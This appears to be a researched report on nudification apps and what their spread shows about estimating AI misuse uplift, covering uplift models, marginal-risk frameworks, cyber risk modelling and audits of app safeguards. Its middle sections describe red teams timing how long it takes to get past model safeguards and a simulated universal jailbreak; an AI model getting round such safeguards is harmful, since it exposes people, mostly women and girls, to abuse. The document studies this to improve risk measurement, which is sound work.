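# What the spread of nudification apps shows about measuring AI misuse uplift

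## Nudification tools and the question of uplift

Nudification tools are apps, websites and messaging bots that use artificial intelligence (AI) to make a fake nude or sexual image of a real person from an ordinary photo. They first drew wide attention in 2019, and the people in the images are overwhelmingly women and girls. People skilled in photo editing could make fake nudes well before these tools existed, by putting one person's face on another person's body. AI made it possible for more people to make them, with less effort.

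In June 2019 the anonymous programmer of an early undressing app defended it in Vice's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*, arguing that Photoshop could do the same job "after a few hours of tutorial" and that the app "doesn't change much" for someone with bad intentions. As a claim about capability, this was nearly right. When Vice's reporters tried the app, it made passable fakes from some clear, well-lit photos but produced visible flaws or failed outright on many others. A skilled editor could make a realistic image by hand in several minutes. A test comparing the best possible fake with the app to the best possible fake without it would probably have found no gain.

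The claim was a poor forecast. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini et al., 2019) reported that the app's makers counted 95,464 active users that June. By the end of July 2020, users of a messaging bot that probably ran on a version of the same software had shared more than 100,000 images in public channels. Nobody measured how many of these people would otherwise have learned photo editing, but it is hard to believe that most would have. AI developers test their systems before release to judge how much they would help people do harm. A test that checked only whether the output went beyond what existing tools could produce would have missed this spread.

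### Terms

Synthetic intimate imagery is sexual images or video of a real person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. The press often calls it "deepfake pornography", a phrase that activists reject because "pornography" implies consent, as Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian note in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Nudification tools are one of several sources of such imagery, since people with more skill can run image models on their own computers. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of how members of internet forums share these resources, includes a low barrier to entry in its definition of nudification applications.

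AI CSAM is child sexual abuse material that is wholly or partly generated by AI. A fake nude of a 15-year-old classmate is both AI CSAM and synthetic intimate imagery, while a sexual image of an invented child is only AI CSAM. US law treats the two differently. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, explains that legislators can criminalise an image of an identifiable child, but the Constitution probably protects an image of an invented one unless it is obscene or the model's training data included real abuse imagery. Pfefferkorn expects online platforms to report everything and leave the authorities to sort it, so the number of reports may not match the number of children whose photos were altered.

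Uplift is how much access to an AI system increases a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with the tools they already had. Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds to a society beyond a stated baseline, such as earlier software or web search. A technology's uplift for one person can therefore differ from its marginal risk. The 2019 app gave almost no uplift to a professional photo editor but a great deal to someone who had never opened an editing program, and far more people are in the second group.

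*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps needed to support a claim about marginal risk: identify the threat and the likely offenders, describe the risk and defences that existed before the technology, show what the technology adds to them, assess how easily society could defend against the addition, and state the remaining uncertainties. The paper judged six of seven published misuse analyses incomplete by this standard. Its own preliminary analysis of digitally altered intimate images found considerable marginal risk from open-weight models, which are AI models whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The baseline already included Photoshop and earlier face-swapping tools, but the newer models still added risk, largely because they were so much easier for non-experts to use.

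### From photo editing to one-click apps

Before 2017, making a convincing fake required skill with photo-editing software. That limited the number of offenders, but they still targeted people who weren't famous. Kingston Courier's *Deepfakes and altered image abuse* recounts how Noelle Martin, an 18-year-old Australian law student, ran a reverse image search and found scores of pornographic images with her face on them.

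Lawmakers had seen this possibility by the 1990s. The Department of Justice's brief in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* cites a Senate report from that decade on the use of computers to alter innocent photographs of children. In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography to computer-generated images. The Supreme Court struck down that wording in 2002, and Congress replaced it the next year with a clause on images "indistinguishable" from real ones. Two decades later, no court had ruled on whether the clause was constitutional. Pfefferkorn suggests this was because computer-generated images had not been realistic enough for the clause to apply. Child-safety researchers began to detect highly realistic AI versions in early 2023, about 27 years after the 1996 law.

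Face-swapping software came into public view in November 2017, when a Reddit user opened a forum for pornographic videos with celebrities' faces in them. Vice reported that a swap then took hundreds of images of the target and days of processing, which made people with many photos online easier targets. Engadget's *Fake porn is the new fake news and the internet isn't ready* (2018) relayed a claim that within weeks a hobbyist had packaged the method as a program for people with no technical background. Some twenty months later, Ajder and colleagues wrote for the detection company Deeptrace that many such programs still required programming knowledge and a powerful graphics processor, and judged them unsuitable for amateurs. Both accounts may be fair, since a program can be easy to open but hard to get a good result from.

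However, amateurs could already pay someone else to make a deepfake. One online business that Ajder and colleagues found needed 250 photos of the target and two days of processing. Prices at such businesses started at $2.99 a video, and individual sellers charged about $30 for a custom one. Ajder and colleagues also found that 99 per cent of the subjects in the pornographic deepfakes they analysed worked in entertainment.

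The undressing app of June 2019 took 30 seconds to process a single photo, and it worked only on images of women. It installed on a home computer like any other program. The free version put a large watermark over the result, and a version without the watermark cost $50. BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* reported that the makers withdrew the app within days, saying that the probability of misuse was too high. Copies stayed in circulation, and two new websites were soon selling what they called an improved version for $1 a photo or $20 a month.

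The bot followed in July 2019, on the messaging platform Telegram. Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli (2020) investigated it for Sensity (formerly Deeptrace) in *Automating Image Abuse*. The bot processed images on remote servers, so users needed only a phone. It was free to use, and about $1.50 bought a dozen credits for removing watermarks and skipping the queue. By the end of July 2020, the two busiest sharing channels held 104,852 images. In a poll on the bot's main channel, 70 per cent of respondents said they wanted to target private individuals and 16 per cent said celebrities. Poll respondents are not a random sample of users, but the investigators found much the same pattern in the shared images.

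By 2020 anyone with a phone could make a fake nude, but only of a woman and only at rough quality. The models of 2022 removed those limits. In April of that year OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which produced near-photographic images from a written description. The company kept the model on its own servers, filtered explicit pictures out of the training data and blocked explicit requests. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) write that they know of no evidence that anyone successfully used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

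Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. A week later, Willison wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) that it was similar to DALL-E, except that Stability AI had "released the whole thing" for anyone to download. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards: a licence that made users responsible for lawful and ethical use, and a safety filter that users could adjust. Kamachee and colleagues judged that neither was a substantial barrier, and variants of the model became effective tools for making synthetic intimate imagery.

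These two models would have scored similarly on a test of photographic realism, but their records of misuse are very different. The models differed in training data as well as access. Stability AI had trained its model on loosely curated web data that included a good deal of explicit material, so a test specifically for explicit output might have distinguished the two in advance.

Stable Diffusion was at first harder for beginners to use than the 2019 bot, because running it at home took some technical confidence and a good graphics card. Early sexual misuse centred on celebrities. That changed from September 2022, when a new technique let users adapt an image model to a particular person with as few as three to five photos. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) puts the requirement for a different, lighter technique at about 20 photos and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade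 computer. Either technique could target most people with a social media account. Once someone has shared a personalised model, others can use it without repeating the preparation.

One-click apps then put a simple interface on top. A user with no technical knowledge can upload a yearbook picture and get a fake nude within minutes, at a quality the 2019 app rarely reached. Kamachee and colleagues trace dozens of these apps to tools built around open-weight models. This account is plausible and fits the timing, but it is partly inference because, as Ding and colleagues point out, the apps' developers do not disclose which models they use. Ding and colleagues also know of no study that has established the connection.

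### Four barriers

The usual summary of this history, that AI "lowered the barrier" to making fake nudes, combines changes in skill, time, money and discovery that did not happen all at once.

The skill needed to make a fake nude fell first, dropping to almost nothing in 2019, three years before the arrival of the models usually blamed for it. There was still a trade-off between skill and quality. In late 2022 a patient hobbyist could make far more realistic and varied images than the bot's users could, and the apps later brought much of that quality to people with no skill. Any claim about how much skill a fake nude requires is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the quality of the image.

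The time needed to make a fake nude image includes the hours spent learning and the minutes spent on each image. An experienced editor who switched to the 2019 app saved only the minutes. A beginner also saved the hours of learning, which matter more because they come before any result, and someone acting on a passing impulse may give up before then. Uplift models, which convert evidence about AI assistance and safeguards into an estimate of added harm, depend heavily on how many would-be offenders give up while learning.

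Before undressing apps existed, people who lacked the skill to make a custom video could pay a stranger to make one. They still had to collect photos (250 in one case), wait two days and let someone else know about the plan. Within a few months of 2019, the price of an undressed photo then dropped from a $50 licence to $1, and to nothing for those who used the bot. For a teenager without a payment card, even the $1 charge may have been the largest obstacle.

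Discovery is the barrier that discussions of AI capability most often leave out. The first undressing app went online on 23 June 2019 and drew little notice until Vice published a critical article on 27 June. The resulting traffic took the website down in less than a day, and Ajder and colleagues think that most of the month's activity fell within those 24 hours. The software had not changed in the four days since its launch, but more people knew about it. Many visitors were presumably just curious, so the surge is better evidence of interest than of how many images were made.

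Later tools did not depend on press coverage to reach users. The Telegram bot gained many of its users through advertising on VK, Russia's largest social network. Ding and colleagues collect more recent examples: thousands of advertisements on Instagram, an audit in which three major search engines returned links to nudification apps within the first 20 results, and a 2026 count that found 55 apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress people. Both companies removed dozens of these apps after press coverage.

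These barriers need different measurements. Researchers can give volunteers a tool and record how much skill and time they need to use it. That shows nothing about how hard the tool is to find, because the volunteers already have it, and little about money if the researchers pay.

### Why the case is useful for measurement

AI developers test their models for help with catastrophic misuse, such as making biological weapons. There are few or no recorded cases of AI-assisted catastrophe, so developers have almost no outcomes against which to check their estimates of how much risk a model adds. Nudification is common enough to measure through surveys, school incidents, hotline reports and web traffic. Researchers also know when the main tools appeared, so they can check whether a given method of estimating uplift would have been roughly accurate.

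Nudification is only partly comparable to weapons development. Someone can make a fake nude in a few minutes without any materials and may have only a slight motive, whereas building a weapon takes a long project, equipment and people who persist through failure. Evidence from nudification is therefore more relevant to cases where a harmful act becomes nearly effortless than to cases where a very hard one becomes somewhat easier.

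Some acts are also easier to see than others. The 104,852 images in the Telegram channels were only those that users chose to share. Users had uploaded photos of over 680,000 women to the bot, according to BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea*, so the public channels may have shown fewer than one case in six. Private individuals are especially easy to miss. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the forum 4chan, found that 55.78 per cent of targets were not celebrities. It argues that earlier research overlooked these people because they are scattered, their images circulate less widely and the public pays them little attention. Some of the apparent shift from actresses in 2019 to classmates and acquaintances later may therefore be due to where researchers looked, because the 2019 figures came from public video sites, where a fake of an unknown person has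 little audience.

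## How uplift models predict harm from lower effort

To estimate the added harm from a fall in effort, a developer needs to know how many people the effort had been stopping. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out an uplift model that combines the fall in effort with that number. The model is part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In this one, an imaginary developer tries to show that its AI assistant adds less than a threshold amount of expected harm per year. The paper doesn't specify the type of harm, so the same calculation could count deaths or financial damage.

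### Risk with and without the AI system

The model uses two curves. The time-cost curve gives the probability that a person succeeds at a harmful project, as a function of the time they spend on it. The willingness-to-pay distribution describes how long people would keep trying before they gave up, so "pay" refers to time rather than money. If someone would give up after six weeks, the height of the time-cost curve at six weeks is that person's chance of success. Averaging over everyone who tries gives the success rate of a typical attempt. Multiplying that by the number of attempts and the damage per success gives the expected harm:

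Expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the time-cost curve and f(t) is the willingness-to-pay distribution. The integral runs over every length of time t from zero upwards.

The developer applies the formula in four steps:

1. Estimate the risk without the AI system. Experts judge how likely a person would be to succeed after a given time with the tools that already exist.
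2. Estimate the risk with the AI system but without safeguards. Experts redraw the time-cost curve, using tests of a version of the model that answers every request.
3. Estimate the risk with safeguards. The developer measures how much time it takes to get past them and adds this to the time-cost curve.
4. Subtract the first estimate from the third. The difference is the uplift.

(The paper prints the second step's curve in the formula for the first step, evidently by mistake, since its text defines a separate curve for the world without AI.)

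For the third step, the developer hires a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards, and gives them a set of harmful requests. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model) and records how long the red team took. If r is the number of requests, Q is the number a person would make per day with the unprotected model, and E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for all of them, then:

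p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

With safeguards, the person reaches the same chance of success, but later. In an invented example, someone makes three requests a day and has a 10 per cent chance of success after 90 requests, or 30 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, they reach 10 per cent on day 90. Safeguards in this model never make the project impossible, so they reduce harm only because some people give up between day 30 and day 90.

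### Who counts as making an attempt

The model covers novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available. It counts an attempt only when a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, so the calculation excludes someone who gives up after an afternoon.

Experts estimate the number of attempts, and the model uses the same number with and without AI. It explicitly assumes that a fixed number of attempts occur each year and that the AI system affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. The model can therefore show AI making attempts more successful, but not more numerous. An appendix to the paper simulates the sudden release of a universal jailbreak, a simple trick that gets unrestricted answers to any question. In an illustrative run, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, which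 would leave the developer time to respond. However, the simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change the rate of attempts.

Leaving out people who would quit within two weeks may not matter much for a long and difficult project. If nobody can succeed that quickly, with or without AI, the result is the same. The simplification fails if AI cuts the time required to less than two weeks. It may also fail when the project still takes longer than that, because the time people are willing to spend probably depends on their chance of success. Someone might spend a month on a project that looks feasible and not even a day on one that looks hopeless.

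Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that developers can make all of them conservative. They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. One request to a nudification tool is enough to cause significant harm, and they say this kind of safety case is difficult to make when a small number of requests can do that.

### An invented example

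The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000,000 people have some interest in making a fake nude of someone they know. Of these, 0.5 per cent would spend 40 hours on it, 10 per cent would spend an hour and 50 per cent would spend a minute. If making the image takes 40 hours, most of it spent learning to use the software, 5,000 people go ahead. If it takes an hour, 100,000 do. If it takes a minute, 500,000 do, which is 100 times as many as when it took 40 hours.

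Suppose researchers run a trial in which they pay one group of volunteers to make an image with the old software and another group to make one with the new tool, and everyone persists to the end. The success rate is 80 per cent with the old software and 95 per cent with the new tool.

| | 40 hours needed | One minute needed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who go ahead | 5,000 | 500,000 | × 100 |
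| Success rate among them | 80% | 95% | × 1.19 |
| People who succeed | 4,000 | 475,000 | × 119 |

The trial detects only the middle row. Its result is correct but would suggest a modest effect, even though the number of successful fakes in the population grows more than a hundredfold. If the researchers also recorded how long each group took, they would see the fall in effort, but they would still need the willingness-to-pay distribution to work out how many more people would try to make a fake.

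Clymer and colleagues' formula gives the right answer here if *a* counts all 1,000,000 interested people and *f(t)* includes those who would stop after a minute. If *a* counts only the 5,000 people who were already prepared to spend 40 hours, the formula gives 750 extra successes instead of 471,000. The estimate can therefore depend far more on what is counted as an attempt than on the measured success rate.

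The hundredfold increase also depends on many people having a weak motive. If 0.5 per cent would spend 40 hours and 0.6 per cent would spend a minute, the same fall in effort would increase the number who go ahead by only a fifth. That may be more realistic for crimes that hardly anyone wants to commit. The example also assumes that everyone interested knows about the tool and that fear of punishment stops none of them.

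### The marginal risk framework

An uplift model represents the rest of society by a few fixed numbers. Clymer and colleagues' model could represent better defences as lower damage per success or a lower chance of success, but someone has to estimate the change separately. Kapoor and colleagues focus on this part of the problem. Their six-step framework for marginal risk, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, contains no formula. In February 2024, they applied it to two kinds of misuse of open-weight models.

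| Step | Synthetic intimate imagery | Automated discovery of software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures | Hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to attack |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Photo editing and face-swapping already produce such images | Attackers already use automated tools, and need only one flaw |
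| 3. Describe existing defences | Platforms can remove known images, but the software is widespread | Defenders search for flaws first, pay others to report them and layer their protections |
| 4. Show what the models add | Users can adapt a model to a particular person, and real incidents have followed | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open-weight models |
| 5. Assess how easy defence would be | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop | Easier, because AI also helps defenders, who have better access to their own systems |
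| 6. State the assumptions | Models already released will stay in use, whatever safeguards later ones have | Defenders will keep better tools and invest in using them, and the balance with attackers will not shift dramatically |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low, unlike the risk from intimate imagery. Much of the difference comes from the fifth step. A program's owner can use the same tool to find and fix flaws, while a nudification tool offers nothing comparable to the woman in the photo.

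The two verdicts also rest on different kinds of evidence. Incidents involving synthetic intimate imagery had already occurred. For software flaws, the fourth step relied on a lack of evidence that attackers had succeeded, at a time when AI models were much weaker at the task. An absence of recorded misuse supports a low estimate of risk from existing models, but is weak evidence about later ones. Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models and defences improved, and they listed their assumptions, so readers can check which ones held.

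### How the low verdict on software flaws has fared

AI now finds many software flaws. In *Bugmageddon?*, Hendrix and Faler (2026) date the change to April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview. They write that AI systems have since been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. Publicly disclosed flaws for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly update in July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to help with patching. Mythos is not an open-weight model, so its record tests the reasoning behind the 2024 verdict but not the verdict itself.

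People usually disclose a software flaw so that its maker can fix it, so a rise in disclosures may be a sign that defence is working. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports an analysis of the first half of 2026 by the security company VulnCheck. Of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent, roughly the rate for all flaws. VulnCheck's researcher concluded that frontier models were, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

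An unchanged exploitation rate is less reassuring when the number of flaws doubles, because the number of exploited flaws doubles too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in 2026 up to August. Zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists, rose only from eight to 11 a month, although there were 22 in August.

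Google's researchers suggested that most of the growth came from flaws that were already public, and that attackers may be using AI to study the patches. In one case, an AI system found a flaw in remote-access software without human direction, and a group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described attack code for a zero-day, or previously unknown, flaw. It was the first such code that Google believed someone had developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use the code widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this.

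VulnCheck counted nearly 500 exploited flaws in six months, several times Google's count, so the two must use different criteria. VulnCheck also found that the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication had held steady at about 200. Neither organisation can count flaws that attackers have found and kept secret.

On balance, the risk added by AI is no longer "low", but part of the reasoning behind that rating has held up. Defenders seem to have benefited more than attackers from better tools for finding flaws, at least until mid-2026. Kapoor and colleagues did not foresee how much faster flaws would be found than fixed. Finding a flaw now takes little effort, but fixing it still takes staff and testing, and attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch before others install it.

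### Cyber risk models with a variable number of attackers

Neither the uplift model nor the marginal risk framework estimates how many more people would try to cause harm if it became easier. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) attempt this for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, using a general method from their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Theirs is one of several proposals. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on what that is. Several people worked on both that paper and the cyberattack paper.

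Murray and colleagues built nine models, each for one type of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Every model multiplies four factors:

- the number of attackers
- the number of attacks each of them attempts per year
- the probability that an attack succeeds
- the damage from a successful attack

The result is an expected loss in dollars per year. AI can change any of the four factors, so these models allow for newcomers in a way that Clymer and colleagues' model does not.

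Murray and colleagues split an attack into steps, such as gaining access to a network, moving through it and encrypting files, and assume that the attacker must succeed at all of them. The probability of success is therefore the product of the probabilities for each step, so small improvements across the steps can raise it substantially. In a five-step attack, raising the chance of success at each step from 70 to 80 per cent raises the overall chance from about 17 to about 33 per cent.

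The team first used data on past attacks and a review by experts to estimate what each factor would be if attackers got negligible help from AI. They then tied the factors to scores on two benchmarks, one made up of puzzles from hacking competitions and the other of real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each of several tasks of increasing difficulty, experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system able to solve that task and all the easier ones. The team assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and left out any improvement in defences.

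The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then revised their estimates. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty, for a single type of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. A computer combined the answers by drawing thousands of random values from the experts' ranges. It took all the factors from one expert at a time so that the final spread reflected the experts' disagreements.

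The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probability of completing a step, partly because a probability cannot exceed one. But at the workshop they also disagreed in substance about whether AI would bring in new attackers. Some argued that the hardest part of joining the ransomware business is being accepted by one of the established groups, one of which had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI does not remove that barrier. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old, freely available code. The reply was that victims pay because they recognise a group's name and believe its threats. An amateur who wants a fake nude needs no such reputation, so these doubts about newcomers do not apply to nudification.

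Murray and colleagues collected estimates from nine people for ransomware, but this took too long to repeat for the other eight types of attack. For those, they instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as each of five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. They also ran the model on the ransomware case, so its estimates could be compared directly with those from the nine people.

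The language model's probability estimates differed from the human ones by 6 per cent on average and never by more than 15 per cent. Its estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70 per cent. These gaps compound because the factors multiply. If the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the damage per attack were each 70 per cent lower, the total would be about 37 times smaller. In the full ransomware model, human experts estimated much larger increases in risk than the language model did, in places by more than a factor of ten. Part of this gap comes from a few very high values that raise the human average.

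It is not clear which estimates were closer to the truth, because nobody has observed the outcomes they describe. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) also found that language models generally gave lower risk ratings than human experts in cybersecurity. That makes the direction of the gap seem less likely to be due to chance, but it does not show that the human experts were right. They may be too pessimistic, and the ransomware study had only nine, all volunteers.

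If the human experts were right, the other eight models probably understate how many additional attacks AI would cause. In two of the eight, covering espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimates showed AI systems available in late 2025 reducing total risk. The language model's explanation was that such tools would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues traced part of the fall to a technical fault. The language model gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the most damaging possibilities and lowered the average. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

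## What the tools demand and how widely they are used

Researchers have audited websites and apps to learn how much effort it takes to make a fake nude, and the audits broadly agree. They have estimated how many people make one mostly from traces that users leave, such as website visits, downloads, payments and forum posts. The resulting figures differ by a factor of about a hundred in places because they count different things.

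### Audits of websites and apps

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 nudification websites in July 2024. They found the sites through campaign groups and online rankings, and recorded what a customer would see on each one without buying anything. They thought it unethical to upload anyone's photo, even a stock image, so their results describe what the sites advertise.

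Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, tested whether face-swapping apps would put a clothed person's face on a nude body. They collected 420 apps from Apple's and Google's stores, but only 155 worked and let the user choose both pictures. They tested each of the 155 with four pairs of AI-generated images, which varied by sex and skin tone.

The third audit, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), examined children's access. The Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, opened four accounts for an invented 13-year-old boy, two of them with parental controls. It searched Apple's and Google's app stores for 14 terms, downloaded the first 15 results for each and tested them on AI-generated photos of women. The accounts gave access to 135 apps that would undress a person or put them into a sexual image or video.

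| | Nudification websites | Face-swap apps | Apps within reach of a 13-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 20 | 155 | 135 |
| Price | $0.31 an image on average, on the cheapest paid plans | About half charged for access; those without safeguards averaged $5.47 | Many had a free version and a paid one |
| What the user supplies | One photo | Two pictures | One or two pictures, sometimes with a written request |
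| Safeguards | Half mentioned consent, none verified it | 70% accepted all four pairs, 19% refused all four | The stores blocked four or five of the 14 search terms |

None of these tools required more skill than an ordinary phone app. How long they take is less certain. University of Florida (2026), which employs several of the website researchers, says the 20 sites produce an image in under 30 seconds for a few cents. The researchers made no images, so the time is presumably the sites' own claim, and "a few cents" fits only the cheapest site, which charged $0.06. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) is less specific about time, reporting that more than 200 services let people without technical skills make an image within minutes.

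One of the 20 websites still sold the labour of a human "expert", who did the work with AI tools. It charged $20 an image, about 65 times the average price on the automated sites. Automated undressing cost $1 a photo in 2019, and the price fell by about two-thirds over the next five years. It seems to have levelled off since. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), lists typical prices of $0.10 to $0.50 an image, although its summary gives $1 as the low end.

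A price drop from $1 to 31 cents probably matters less than whether a user has to pay at all. Eight of the 20 websites offered a free fake nude, but all eight blurred it or covered it with a large watermark. Free results were easier to get in the app stores, where 48 of the face-swap apps accepted all four pairs of images without requiring a purchase.

### How well the safeguards worked

The websites relied on the customer's word. Six of the 20 never asked users to confirm that they were adults. Seven stated only in their terms of service that the person in the photo had to be an adult. ISD found much the same in April 2026 when it checked 163 sites that appeared to be open to British users. Two verified the user's age, 61 asked users to click to confirm that they were adults, and 100 did neither. British law had required robust age checks for pornography since July 2025.

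Thirty face-swap apps refused every nude image, which shows that a small developer can add a working filter. Another 16 refused some pairs and accepted others, and in half of those apps the filter failed only on a person with darker skin. Several apps warned users not to upload explicit material and then processed it anyway. In Apple's store, 80 per cent of apps accepted all four pairs, compared with 59 per cent in Google's. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that this is because Google explicitly required AI apps to block prohibited content and Apple did not at the time.

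The headline figure of 70 per cent is the share of unsafe apps among those that worked and accepted any two pictures. The 109 unsafe apps make up 26 per cent of all 420 that the searches returned. The first figure is a better measure of how often developers neglect safeguards. The second is closer to the chance that an app picked at random from the search results is unsafe, but it is probably too low because the researchers did not test apps that swap faces only in video.

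Neither study measured how convincing the images were. Gibson and colleagues had no images of their own to examine, and Daffalla and colleagues counted a swap as successful if the face appeared on the nude body, even when the app had blurred part of the picture. The audits therefore show that almost anyone can get some result, but they don't show what share of users get an image that would deceive a classmate.

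Parental controls made little difference on the 13-year-old's accounts. Apple and Google base age ratings on developers' descriptions of their apps, so a tool described as a photo editor can receive a rating suitable for children. A parent who approves each download would see nothing wrong. When the companies later removed some of the apps from their stores, the copies already installed on the test phones kept working.

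An auditor who installs an app from the store may also see less than some users do. AI Forensics, a non-profit research group, examined an app that offered hairstyles and outfits to people who installed it in the usual way. People who came through certain advertisements on Meta's platforms could instead see tools for making sexual images. 林 (2026) reports in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* that the group connected 444 app records to the same network. Daffalla and colleagues left advertised results out of their sample and installed apps from the stores, so they would probably have seen only the harmless version of such an app.

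*Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the network as more than 400 apps and websites, but they were not all on sale at once. On 11 September 2026, AI Forensics could still find 27 of the apps in Google's store and 21 in Apple's. The figure of more than 400 is better evidence of how often the developers replaced their apps than of how many a user could choose from on any one day.

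### From model to app

A customer can make a fake nude with so little effort because other people have already done the difficult work. Ding and colleagues trace a chain that starts with training data, AI models and the interfaces built on them. It continues with services that keep the tools online, help users find them, take payments and spread the images.

There is now somewhat firmer evidence that nudification apps are built on open-weight models. Gibson and colleagues found that many nudification websites mention building on open-source models. These self-descriptions support what Kamachee and colleagues had inferred, though they are not proof. Separate evidence comes from people who make images without a commercial app. *From Celebrities to Anyone* used a commercial detector to identify the models behind images and videos on a 4chan board. The detector attributed 42.4 per cent of the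 fully synthetic images to Stable Diffusion and its successor SDXL, and 66.5 per cent of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model. The researchers left out photos in which AI had replaced only the clothing, because the detector often mistakes them for real ones. Nudification apps typically make this kind of picture, so the figures are weak evidence about which models the apps use.

People who want to sell fake nudes no longer need their own model either. Five of the 20 websites sold other businesses access to their systems for $20 to $299 a month. The most expensive plan included an account manager and a marketing plan. AI has therefore reduced the effort for sellers as well as users, and a new site may add nothing to what the technology can do.

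The number of sites is a poor guide to the number of businesses. When ISD examined 28 popular sites, it found at least 12 groups of domains that each showed signs of a common operator. Some operators ran several brands to reach different audiences, which also kept them online if one site went down.

The sites depend on a few large technology companies. For *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, an investigation published by Indicator, Lakatos reviewed 85 sites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Users could sign in to 53 of the sites (62 per cent) with a Google account, a similar share to the 12 out of 20 that Gibson and colleagues found about a year earlier. ISD saw no evidence that such companies knew what their services were supporting.

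Eight of the 20 websites also ran affiliate programmes, which pay other people to bring in customers. Those that stated their terms paid 25 to 50 per cent of the revenue from each new user. One service claims that its affiliates have made $2.6 million, but Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* could not verify this. *It Takes a Forum* found links on Reddit to 54 commercial nudification apps over five and a half months of 2025, many of them in promotional posts.

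Counts of ads vary widely, even for the same platforms and year. The Next Web (2026) reported more than 7,600 ads from 43 Facebook pages that the Tech Transparency Project had connected to one Chinese company. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found that 5,909 of the ads in its sample promoted sites or publishers Indicator had already reported to Meta. AI Forensics counted over 84,000 ads that matched the pattern of the disguised network it investigated. All three counts may be right, since each group searched for different advertisers, but none shows how many people went on to make an image.

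Advertising seems to account for few visits, at least to websites. ISD estimated that about 52 per cent of visitors to the ten busiest sites between December 2025 and February 2026 came directly, for example by typing in the address. Another 25 per cent came through unpaid search results, 16 per cent through links on other websites, 3.6 per cent through social media and 2.7 per cent through display advertising. However, someone who sees an advertisement for a site and types in its address the next day counts as a direct visitor, so these shares understate the effect of promotion.

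### Website traffic

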